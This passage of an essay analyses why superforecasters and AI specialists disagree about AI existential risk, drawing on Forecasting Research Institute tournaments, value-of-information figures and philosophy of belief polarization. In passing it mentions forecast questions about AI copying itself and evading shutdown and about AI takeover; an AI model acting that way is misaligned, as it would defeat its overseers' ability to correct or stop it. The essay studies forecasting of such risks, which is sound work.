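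Alexander, who writes about AI risk from inside the movement rather than as an AI researcher, comes closest to a confession. He had tried two AI forecasters on a project to end the common cold. Their estimates of the chance of halving the rate of colds by 2040 were 7% and 8.8%, a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, and he was impressed. He then asked the same systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. His movement had recently put its money and energy into getting such a treaty.

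He decided that AI forecasters are not good at this kind of question, and noted that AI experts had done better than superforecasters on AI in the past. Then he conceded that it was "a bad look" to reject the forecasts the first time they challenged his worldview. His stated reason is respectable and may be right. But the systems had used the same general method on colds, also over many years, and the forecast he rejected was the one that threatened his side's plans. That looks more like discounting a forecast for its conclusion than loyalty to mechanistic arguments. To show otherwise, he would have to dismiss a forecast of 60% just as readily.

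## What happened when the two groups exchanged arguments

In its two projects, the Forecasting Research Institute gave superforecasters and specialists months to argue and paid them for it. Their forecasts hardly changed, which suggests that poor explanation wasn't the only reason each group dismissed the other's evidence. We can learn more from the participants' reasons, and from their answers about what would change their minds, than from the final forecasts.

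### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, only about 30 of whom were experts in AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses the totals for superforecasters and experts, but the table in the same post has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

Over the tournament's four stages, participants revised their forecasts and worked in teams to summarize the arguments in writing. FRI gave prizes for good explanations. It couldn't reward accuracy on questions about 2050 or 2100, so it used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants made their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those whose predictions came closest scored best. This gave people a reason to find out what the other group thought, but not to move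 their own forecasts toward it.

The median forecasts for AI at the end were:

| Outcome caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

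Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups also disagreed about other dangers, but they disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

The smallest figures are somewhat suspect because the answer format can affect them. When FRI asked the public about extinction, people who answered in odds gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee thought this would have affected the tournament less, because the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a small fraction of such an effect would be large compared with the eightfold gap between the groups on extinction by 2100.

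Part of that gap came from disagreement about timing. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that by 2070 there would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters' and was now six times. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, a ratio of just over two. These ratios are rough, because only about 20 AI experts answered. Still, superforecasters who give a 3% chance of extinction once AGI exists have not entirely dismissed the specialists' argument.

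The groups also agreed to a surprising extent on what to do. FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share. The one exception was after the tournament, when superforecasters divided an imaginary $50 billion from scratch and put nuclear risk first.

### Why forecasts stayed where they were

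Karger and colleagues cite two patterns in support of their view that participants were looking for confirmation. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. They also overestimated how much long-range AI risk other participants would forecast.

An unbiased forecaster could produce the first pattern. Someone who thinks that AI will become lethal only after it surpasses people, and that this is still some way off, should make unremarkable forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second pattern is better evidence of bias, because it involves a mistake that FRI could check. But people with worried colleagues may just have assumed that those colleagues were representative of the participants. A forecaster unusually relaxed about AI could make the same mistake and underestimate everyone else's concern.

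Superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring overall, but Hadshar reports that their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. The higher overall score may therefore not mean that superforecasters understood the disagreement better. They are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply have known their friends' opinions. Within each group, those who predicted others best also gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate of extinction risk among the top fifth of AI experts was 0.24%, but that group had five people.

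Another result fits the confirmation account better. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. An argument about how developers train AI gives little reason to worry more about nuclear war, so something more general than knowledge of AI must also have separated the worried from the unworried, perhaps temperament or a habit of assuming failure by default.

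Some participants offered the simpler explanation that the debate had been poor. Rosenberg and colleagues quote two of them. Damien Laird thought engagement fell as the tournament went on, with fewer comments and messages. Peter McCluskey did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He said he had spent so long on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent AI progress was hype, and he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed with them.

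Others described the experience in comments under the announcement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. Feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then this participant had forgotten most of the reasoning. Their teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant had wanted to set up calls, because they doubted they had ever had a conversation in a comment thread that changed minds on both sides. One commenter put the dropout rate at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, so the experts who stayed to argue may not have been typical even of those who signed up.

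One participant agreed that dropouts had contributed, but thought other causes were stronger, including experts' bias towards high estimates and superforecasters' bias towards low ones. The same person wondered whether "strong team identities" had made both sides stubborn. Of these complaints, this comes closest to the identity explanation, although the tournament itself may have created those identities. FRI labelled people as superforecasters or experts and scored them on how well they predicted each group's forecasts, which probably kept them aware of which side they were on. In the ballot experiment described earlier, people leaned towards a side that researchers had assigned to them minutes before.

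### The 2023 collaboration

FRI designed its second project partly to test these complaints. For eight weeks, the eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants discussed AI on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had an hour-long call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls and intervened on the forum when an exchange became combative.

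FRI asked the skeptics to do extra reading, including Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics did not change their views more despite this extra study, which suggests that hours of study alone were not enough to change people's minds.

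The median skeptic's forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned forecast from 25% to 20%. (FRI counted extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years.) These changes correspond to likelihood ratios of 1.2 and 0.75. Both are very weak evidence compared with the test result that the skeptics said would multiply their odds by ten.

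The arguments achieved even less than these small shifts suggest. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Their average fell slightly, from 0.54% to 0.46%, although the median rose. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, which looks more like persuasion, but three of the six said policymakers and the public had begun to take the danger seriously. One of the three went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and leading figures in AI were signing a public statement about the risk.

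Of the other three, one had learned more about how often species died out after humans arrived, one now thought an AI takeover was more likely to stop short of existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason. So the debate can account for at most three of the six changes, unless it also influenced how people read the news. The concerned specialists were evidently able to change their forecasts within weeks. Several did so in response to what governments and other people did, which didn't require accepting the skeptics' way of reasoning.

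FRI had recruited all eleven skeptics from the 2022 tournament, so their starting forecast of 0.10% was what they believed after months of argument about these risks. The project therefore measured how a second, better round of argument affected people who were still unconvinced after the first.

Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation for the 2023 result, because each side could list most of the other's best arguments. However, the concerned participants' own list began with the argument that humanity survives only if many things go right. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, noticed that the skeptics had left this argument out of their account of the concerned side, though they had included the difficulty of alignment, the speed of progress and the weakness of base rates. The skeptics may therefore have understood every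 part of the case except the one that made the estimates so high.

The skeptics didn't think AI was safe. At a participant's suggestion, FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of them over the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. For the period before 2100, the figures were 7.6% and 35%. The skeptics expected most of the danger later, with 12% in the following century and 20% after 2200. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

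The skeptics volunteered a 30% chance of disaster, which suggests they weren't protecting a comforting conclusion. Their estimate fits a belief that things change slowly, which they applied to disasters as well as to progress. But they could hold that belief either as a considered prior or because it marks someone as a good superforecaster.

### Measuring what would change a mind

FRI also asked participants how they would respond to future events. Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all about what might happen by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions based on these ideas, and about an hour on each of four. For every question, they gave the probability that the event would happen and their forecast of existential catastrophe if it did. FRI used these answers to calculate what each participant should forecast if it didn't happen.

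The *value of information* of a question is how much uncertainty a person expects to lose by learning the answer. The uncertainty in a probability p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

where the logarithms are to base 10. It is zero when p is 0 or 1, because the person is then certain, and highest when p is 50%. Suppose someone thinks an event has probability c, and would forecast p₁ if it happened and p₀ if it didn't. The value of information is then

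H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)]

or the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty after learning the answer. A perfect oracle, who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen, would remove all the uncertainty, so the maximum value is H(p). FRI gives each question's value as a percentage of this maximum.

"Riley", one of the concerned group, put the risk of catastrophe at 30%. Riley gave a 20% chance that a group of leading alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their own estimates by 2030. Riley would then lower the forecast to 15%. If the researchers didn't halve their estimates, Riley should raise it to 33.8%, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 30%. Riley's uncertainty is 0.265 now and would be 0.259 on average afterwards. The difference is 0.0064, or 2.43% of the maximum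 possible reduction. A value of 2 or 3% can therefore be meaningful, since here it reflects a one-in-five chance of halving a forecast.

A person's current forecast should equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later, which also limits how open-minded the skeptics could appear. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or above, because that alone would put their forecast over 0.1% today. When skeptics said that little was likely to change their minds by 2030, they were partly repeating that they thought catastrophe very unlikely.

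No single question was expected to resolve much of the disagreement. The most useful was the one described earlier, about whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and evade being switched off. For the median pair among the 121 possible pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that reduction would come from the case in which evaluators found no such ability, which would reassure the concerned group.

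Knowing the answers to several popular questions in the AI debate had no value for the median member of either group. These included whether US growth would average 4% a year until 2030, and whether the government would require testing before companies release AI systems. The skeptics wanted to know about new lethal technologies and AI interference in elections, while the concerned wanted to know about war between major powers and progress on alignment. Research on one group's main doubts would therefore be of little use to the other group.

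### Whose change of mind counts

For each group, the most valuable question about events before 2030 was whether people on its own side would change their minds. One question asked whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 5% or more, up from about 0.4%. The other asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say that their estimate of existential risk had halved. The median answers were:

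| | Superforecasters rise to 5% | Alignment researchers halve their estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics: chance it happens by 2030 | 5% | 3% |
| Skeptics: risk of catastrophe if it does | 1% | 0.10% |
| Skeptics: share of maximum value | 1.15% | 0% |
| Concerned: chance it happens by 2030 | 30% | 20% |
| Concerned: risk of catastrophe if it does | 28% | 6% |
| Concerned: share of maximum value | 0.43% | 2.43% |

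The median skeptic would multiply their forecast by ten if superforecasters became worried, but wouldn't change it if alignment researchers became less worried. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about the researchers would have kept their forecasts the same. The concerned group would have paid some attention to superforecasters, though far less than to alignment researchers. The question about the researchers was also the one most likely to drive the groups further apart. Both groups expected that the researchers would not halve their estimates, and in that case concerned people like Riley would become more worried while most skeptics would not change their forecasts.

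Rosenberg and colleagues think there is a more likely explanation for this than identity, though identity would also predict that each group listens to its own members and ignores the other's. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would change yours. Psychologists call this *informational* influence, as opposed to *normative* influence, in which people go along with their group because it is their group. "Gus", a skeptic, gave an informational reason. He said the alignment researchers seemed to think very differently from him and hadn't convinced him so far, so whether he followed a change in their views would depend on why they had changed them.

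The informational reading explains why a trusted person's change of mind matters, but not why each group trusts the people it does. A skeptic may trust superforecasters because of their scores, and a specialist may trust alignment researchers because they know the subject, which are both good reasons. Either may also trust people who reason in a familiar way because those people are like them. Telling participants why the forecasts had changed would help separate these possibilities. If only information matters, then once participants have the new evidence, it should make no difference who found it persuasive first.

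The two questions aren't symmetrical, and the table exaggerates the difference in trust. Suppose the median skeptic had respected the alignment researchers enough to copy them, and would have halved their own forecast from 0.10% to 0.05%, the same proportional change as Riley's. With only a 3% chance of it happening, the question would have been worth just 0.06% of the maximum to the skeptic, compared with 2.43% to Riley. The measure could barely have detected the skeptics' trust even if it had existed. The better evidence that it didn't is that most of them said they wouldn't change their forecasts.

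A more serious difficulty is that both questions are about people moving towards the other side. When superforecasters become worried, that contradicts a skeptic's view but supports a specialist's, and the reverse is true when alignment researchers become less worried. People usually learn more from news that contradicts their views. A skeptic at 0.1% learns little from hearing that someone has come down from 20% to 10%, because the skeptic already thought 20% was far too high.

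So the questions vary both whose opinion has changed and whether the change is unwelcome. FRI could have separated these by asking skeptics what they would do if alignment researchers doubled their estimates, and asking the concerned group what they would do if superforecasters cut theirs by 90%. If either group ignored such news, that would be much stronger evidence of distrust. FRI asked no questions of this kind in the project. Two other questions, one about lethal technologies and one about a solution to alignment, depended on the judgement of one side's experts and had the same flaw.

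The answers were also quick, since both questions were in the ten-minute set, and there is reason to doubt such forecasts. FRI asked twice about a pair of incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. If these happened, the median concerned participant expected to raise their risk estimate to 37% in the ten-minute version, but to lower it to 17% after about an hour's thought. Participants' predictions of their own reactions could also be wrong. The concerned group mostly expected particular policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several later lowered them because politicians had started paying attention.

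### What the debates could not separate

Eight weeks of unchanged forecasts do not prove that something other than reason influenced the participants. Elsewhere in science, people who take part in an *adversarial collaboration*, a joint project between opponents, often keep their views as well. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had done this, about 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Those researchers could run studies together, whereas FRI's participants mainly had arguments to exchange about a catastrophe that might happen decades later.

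A small survey suggests that familiarity with a subject can, by itself, make people hard to persuade. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard on the danger of superhuman AI. The speaker was Soares, one of the five researchers in FRI's question. Estimates rose among 60% of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 39% of those with moderate exposure, and 22% of those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the experts had about as much room to raise theirs as everyone else.

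People who have heard an argument before learn little from hearing it again, so they may ignore it for reasons other than loyalty. However, the audience had chosen to attend, and the median estimate was already about 50% before Soares spoke. The survey identified no superforecasters and didn't ask about identity. It adds a plausible reason for the lack of movement in FRI's projects, but we can't tell from it how much that reason explains.

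FRI had also chosen the 2023 participants because they disagreed, so they are a poor guide to how a typical superforecaster or specialist would respond. FRI left out people near the middle, who might have moved more. The groups differed in community as well as method. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Skeptics who trusted superforecasters and specialists who trusted alignment researchers were relying on people who used methods similar to their own and who were also more likely to be their friends, colleagues or potential employers. A superforecaster from within the effective altruism movement, or a worried specialist from outside it, would be more informative than another typical member of either group.

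Neither project measured identity. FRI didn't ask participants how much their way of reasoning mattered to their sense of self, or what their colleagues would think if they abandoned it. It noticed that skeptics spent longer on each question, met deadlines more often and answered emails readily, which might mean they were more conscientious. Some early readers of the 2023 report suspected that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Such personality differences could lead people to different methods and different friends, and an observer could easily mistake this for the effect of identity.

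Readers of FRI's summary disagreed about whether the concerned group really preferred long theoretical arguments. One suggested that the preference came from the position they had to defend. A skeptic only has to point out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, while someone who expects the future to break with the past has to explain how, which takes several steps. If this is right, people would change methods when they changed sides. A superforecaster predicting something unprecedented would have to build a theory, and a safety researcher disputing such a prediction would ask for the track record.

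Another reader accepted this but thought it didn't rescue the argument, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. The reader also thought the specialists had more at stake personally, because they are among the most important people in history if they are right about AI, while a superforecaster who raised an estimate from 0.1% to 2 or 3% would lose little. I think the superforecaster would lose more than that, since a twentyfold increase after years of practice with probabilities would mean admitting a very large error. But even if specialists are motivated by a wish to matter, that would attach them to the conclusion that AI is dangerous rather than to mechanistic arguments in general.

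FRI has proposed checking whether the groups differ in the same way when they debate topics other than AI. If the specialists also trust long theoretical arguments about pandemics or the economy, they have a general method, and it might be part of who they are. One of the readers pointed out that if they trust such arguments only about AI, they may be using special pleading to defend an idea they are attached to.

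## When discounting the other group's evidence is justified

Two people can hear the same argument, reason correctly and end up further apart than they began. If superforecasters and AI specialists have been doing this, identity isn't needed to explain why months of debate changed their views so little.

### One argument, two likelihood ratios

Suppose Ana and Ben both give AI a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 99, and then read the same essay arguing that it will. Ana thinks there was a 90% chance that somebody would write an essay this persuasive if the danger were real, and a 9% chance if it weren't. Her likelihood ratio is 10, so her odds become 10 to 99 and her forecast rises to about 9%. Ben agrees with the 90%, but he thinks clever people can make a persuasive case for almost anything, so he puts the chance at 75% if the danger isn't real. His likelihood ratio is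 1.2, so his forecast rises to about 1.2%.

Neither has made a mistake. Bayes' rule needs a likelihood ratio, and they had to get theirs from somewhere else. More reading would only drive them further apart. After two more essays with the same ratios, Ana would be at 91% and Ben at 1.7%. (Ana should first check that the essays are independent. Three writers who have all read one another may have supplied little more than one argument.)

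So the Forecasting Research Institute's participants not converging is not, by itself, a sign that method is a matter of identity for them. Ana and Ben can still argue about Ben's 75%, because it is a factual claim about how easily people produce persuasive essays on dangers that don't exist, and he could be wrong.

### How shared evidence can drive people apart

Ana and Ben moved in the same direction, but in *belief polarization*, two people with opposing beliefs see the same evidence and each becomes more confident in their own. Many psychologists have called this irrational, but *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that it can be rational.

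In one of their examples, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that he is the stronger player, while the other thinks Smith is playing black and concludes the opposite. If the state of the board depended only on who was stronger, and the spectators agreed on how, their beliefs would have to shift in the same direction. Their beliefs can shift in opposite directions because the state of the board also depends on who is playing white, and they disagree about that.

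Jern and colleagues apply this to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Both sides became surer of their views. Suppose a supporter is 80% confident that the penalty deters crime, but thinks most experts disagree and that researchers tend to find what they expect. The supporter can reasonably blame the unwelcome study on the researchers' bias. An opponent with the reverse beliefs can do the same with the other study. With the probabilities in the paper's model, the supporter's confidence that the penalty deters crime rises to 88%, while the opponent's falls from 20% to 12%.

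In another experiment, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Each side again became more certain. Supporters may have expected breakdowns and judged safety by whether the containment worked, while opponents may have taken any breakdown as a sign of danger. Readers could easily split the same way over a report that testers had caught an AI system misbehaving.

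Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiments can't rule out the possibility that participants reasoned like this. When the researchers filled in their models with random probabilities, beliefs diverged in 5% to 12% of trials. Rational polarization is therefore possible, but anyone who uses it as an excuse should be able to name the other factor that they and their opponent disagree about.

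The excuse is weaker when people can predict which way their opinions will move. In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst points out that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's opinion now has to match their estimate of the opinion they will rationally hold later, so someone who expects a debate to make them more convinced should be more convinced already. Yet people can often predict which way they will drift, and Dorst gives ideological sorting as evidence in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*. He thinks predictable drift can still be rational, but he has to give up the standard assumptions to defend it. A newcomer to an AI safety group or a forecasting team can probably guess which way their estimate of AI risk will go, and that predictable shift is harder to justify than not changing their mind in an argument with the other side.

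### The forecasters' case against long theoretical arguments

Ben needs reasons for his ratio of 1.2. A superforecaster could offer several.

One justification is that people develop and spread arguments for reasons other than their truth. People who find a theory of AI doom compelling are more likely to work on AI safety, where they refine the theory and teach it to others. Most people who find it weak do something else and never write a rebuttal. A newcomer therefore hears a polished case and few polished objections, whether or not the theory is right. This is a good reason for caution, although AI companies have plenty of money and motive to supply the objections.

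The superforecaster might add that the argument relies on vague concepts. A mathematical proof can run to hundreds of steps and still be reliable because each step is exact. In an argument about AI, the meaning of words such as "intelligence" and "goal" can change between steps, and without a test at each step nobody may notice. This vagueness weakens the argument more than its length does. Specialists can reduce it by defining a goal in terms of what a system does in an experiment, and the superforecaster should discount their argument less when they do.

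A reader who can't find the flaw in an argument can sometimes reasonably assume that there is one. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, gives the example of Zeno, the ancient Greek who argued that motion is impossible. Zeno's contemporaries almost certainly lacked the mathematics to say what was wrong with his arguments, but they were right to reject them because they had seen things move. Nobody has seen people live safely alongside machines far more capable than themselves, so a reader who can't fault the specialists' argument has much less reason to assume that it fails.

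The last premise is that arguments of this type have a bad record. Choosing examples can't establish how often they fail, and there are examples on both sides. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and they didn't. But in 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that more carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet, long before anyone could measure it happening. Even a bad record wouldn't justify Ben's ratio.

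To see why, suppose a historian studied 200 technologies, of which 20 turned out to be dangerous and 180 didn't. Theorists had warned about 12 of the dangerous ones and 54 of the harmless ones, so 82% of their 66 warnings were false alarms. But they had warned about 60% of the dangerous technologies and only 30% of the harmless ones, so a warning has a likelihood ratio of 2 and should double a listener's odds that a technology is dangerous. For Ben to be right, theorists would have to warn about harmless technologies at almost the same rate as dangerous ones, which is a much stronger claim than that their warnings are usually wrong.

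Specialists also reply that theory may be the only evidence available about a rare event. Lohn (2026) observes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that existential risks from AI have no history of repeated events, so most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance. Forecasters who wait for a record of extinctions before accepting the risk will not be warned in time.

The lack of better evidence doesn't make a theory more reliable. If the only witness to a crime is a liar, the jury shouldn't believe him just because nobody else was there. Lohn uses a courtroom example to argue that discounting testimony also doesn't turn it into evidence for the opposite conclusion. Mrs. Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony gives the jury 80% support for his guilt, but the other 20% isn't evidence that he is innocent, because an unreliable witness may still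 have named the right man.

Similarly, a superforecaster who rejects the theory of AI doom as probably unsound should only return to the forecast they held before hearing it. If that forecast is 0.1%, the figure must come from other evidence, which for most superforecasters is the historical record.

### The specialists' case against base rates

The specialists who discount that record start from a premise that superforecasters accept, which is that a past frequency helps predict the next case only if the causes that produced it still operate.

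The specialists also say that humanity's survival record mostly reflects natural risks. Our ancestors' survival for hundreds of thousands of years is good evidence that asteroids, volcanoes and natural plagues rarely wipe out a species as widespread as ours. It is weak evidence about the risk from technology, because for nearly all of that time people had no technology that could kill everyone.

The more relevant record is short, because people have had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years. If the chance of a civilisation-ending disaster had been 1% each year, humanity would have had a 45% chance of avoiding one for the whole period. So 80 years without such a disaster are compatible with a risk that would make survival to 2100 uncertain. A superforecaster can lengthen the record by adding older and less dangerous technologies, but each addition makes the cases less like advanced AI.

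The specialists then claim that AI will remove the protection people had against earlier inventions, which was time to notice the damage and respond. People had that time because engines and pesticides, though they can do great harm, can't anticipate attempts to stop them. An AI system that could outplan people might not leave them that time.

Superforecasters disagree here, and the specialists can't use the record to persuade them. The claim that AI will remove the old protections is a mechanistic argument, so anyone who distrusts such arguments will distrust this reason for setting base rates aside. The superforecasters also defend their discount with evidence that the other group discounts. When they say that long theoretical arguments usually fail, they are citing a base rate, and the specialists have already said that base rates don't apply to AI.

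The usual reply to the specialists is that people are always saying that this time is different, and are often wrong. As with the theorists' warnings, the strength of this claim as evidence depends on how much more often people make it when it's true than when it's false. Promoters and alarmists have made it about a great many inventions, so on its own it is very weak evidence. It is stronger when someone explains what the difference is and what we should observe if it is real, because fewer people could do that for a harmless invention.

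If the past is no guide to AI, specialists who discount a reassuring record are left with ignorance, not grounds for an alarming forecast. Lohn shows how a single probability can hide this ignorance. A forecast of 25% could come from an expert with strong evidence on both sides, who is 25% certain that a catastrophe will happen and 75% certain that it won't, or from one who is 0.1% certain that it will, 0.3% certain that it won't, and ignorant about the rest. Lohn wants analysts to ask for these figures separately. That would help, but someone who is nearly ignorant will find almost anything plausible, including many dangers that nobody should spend money on.

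### When a leg is really broken

Some psychologists objected to using base rates for individuals. Meehl's 1954 book quotes Gordon Allport, who wrote that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it is "a fatal non-sequitur" to conclude that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport was right that a particular boy might be different, but anyone who knows only the boy's background has no better estimate than 80%. Allport's objection could also be used against any base rate.

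Meehl's professor, whose broken leg will keep him from the movies whatever the formula predicts, illustrates a better kind of objection. Anyone can check that he is in a hip cast, including people who want the formula to be right. Everyone understands why a hip cast would keep him at home, and would have said so before he broke his leg. Hip casts are also rare enough that whoever built the formula had little chance to allow for them. An exception is legitimate when it has these three features.

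Most apparent exceptions don't justify overruling a formula, and overruling it freely makes predictions less accurate. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the movies on each of 100 Fridays, and he goes on 84. A friend who overrules the formula only on the two Fridays when the professor is in a cast gets 86 right. Now suppose the friend also overrules it on 18 other Fridays because the professor looked tired or the reviews were bad, and neither sign helps predict whether he will go. He will still go on about 15 of those Fridays, so the friend loses 15 correct predictions, gains 3, and finishes with 74, which is 10 fewer than the formula.

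Overruling a formula's yes-or-no predictions improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong more than half the time in the cases overruled. Experts are especially likely to forget this because they know enough to find something unusual about almost every case. Each exception feels like insight, and few experts keep count of how their exceptions turned out. This may help explain the record of the clinicians who overruled formulas.

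The specialists' argument for treating AI as an exception is only partly like the example of the man in a hip cast. Anyone can test whether AI systems outperform people at a given task, just as anyone can check whether the man is wearing a cast. But it is much less certain that people would then lose control than that the man will stay at home.

However, a forecast of a rare event is much more sensitive to a doubtful exception than a forecast of a common one. If there is a 5% chance that the professor has broken his leg, the chance that he goes to the movies falls only from 84% to about 80%. But if a forecaster who puts the risk from AI at 0.1% on the basis of the past admits a 5% chance that the past is no guide, and that the risk would then be 20%, their forecast should rise to about 1.1%, eleven times as high. A superforecaster who rejects the specialists' exception as unproven may therefore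 still need to adjust their forecast substantially to account for it.

But anyone with a frightening story can demand the same adjustment. A superforecaster who made it for twenty unrelated technologies would put the chance of at least one disaster at about 18%. Superforecasters need a way to tell which stories deserve a probability of 5% and which deserve one near zero, and that again means judging how reliable each kind of argument is.

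### Standards nobody checked

Ana and Ben each reasoned correctly from an estimate of how reliable such essays are, but they may have picked up those estimates from people they admired. If Ben learned his from other superforecasters, Ana learned hers from AI safety researchers, and neither ever checked, then they are only repeating what their groups already thought, even though they reasoned correctly. This is the best answer to the merit explanation, because a discount can follow from a person's standards even when those standards come from the group.

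The philosopher G. A. Cohen worried about beliefs with this sort of origin. In his lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, he compares his own strongly political upbringing to a religious one. Both produce intense belief in things other people think false, along with a powerful feeling of unity among the believers.

Education can have a similar effect. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) discusses Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford mostly accepted a distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that are true because of how the world is. Those who studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he apparently held his view because he had gone to Oxford, since that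 was no reason to think it was true.

Vavova argues that people should revise a belief with such a history when they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't rely on the belief or the arguments for it. She doesn't think the history alone is enough, because all their beliefs have one. She imagines volunteers who read data on pet therapy and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then reveal that they had subliminally primed half of the volunteers to read the data that way. A volunteer can't dismiss this by reasoning that, because pet therapy does work, they must have been in the half that wasn't primed.

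Cohen was in much the same position. He thought the two universities were equally good, and at least one had led its students into error, so the error might well be his. He could have kept his confidence if he'd had a separate reason to distrust Harvard, such as an unusually charismatic professor whom students there tended to follow.

Superforecasters' scores give them an independent check on their judgement that Cohen lacked, because the scores don't depend on what they think about AI. Specialists have a check too when they predict how a new system will behave and then test it. But neither check covers forecasts of what AI will do to humanity by 2100. Vavova wouldn't require either group to prove that it is reliable on that question before holding an opinion, because a general demand for such proof would leave nobody entitled to believe much. But she would require both to respond to signs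 of error. When two well-informed groups give forecasts that differ by a factor of more than a hundred, at least one of them is probably doing something badly wrong, and neither can show that it isn't the one at fault by appealing to the method in dispute.

The best defence of inherited standards is Schoenfield's *Permission to Believe* (2014). She argues that the same evidence can sometimes justify more than one opinion, because people can have different but equally reasonable standards for judging it. For example, someone who keeps seeing black ravens will at some point be justified in believing that all ravens are black, but it would be odd if reason required everyone to start believing it at exactly the twenty-eighth raven. Schoenfield thinks that in cases like this, people who learn that their community shaped their belief don't have to give it up.

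There is surely no single correct weight for a long theoretical argument either, so ratios of 1.2 and 2 might both be reasonable, though it is harder to believe that 1.2 and 10 both are. Simpson (2017) also argues, in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, that Schoenfield's appeal to standards doesn't remove the arbitrariness that critics of her view object to. Even if several standards are reasonable, people can break their own. A superforecaster who distrusts long theoretical arguments has to distrust the ones that predict safety as well.

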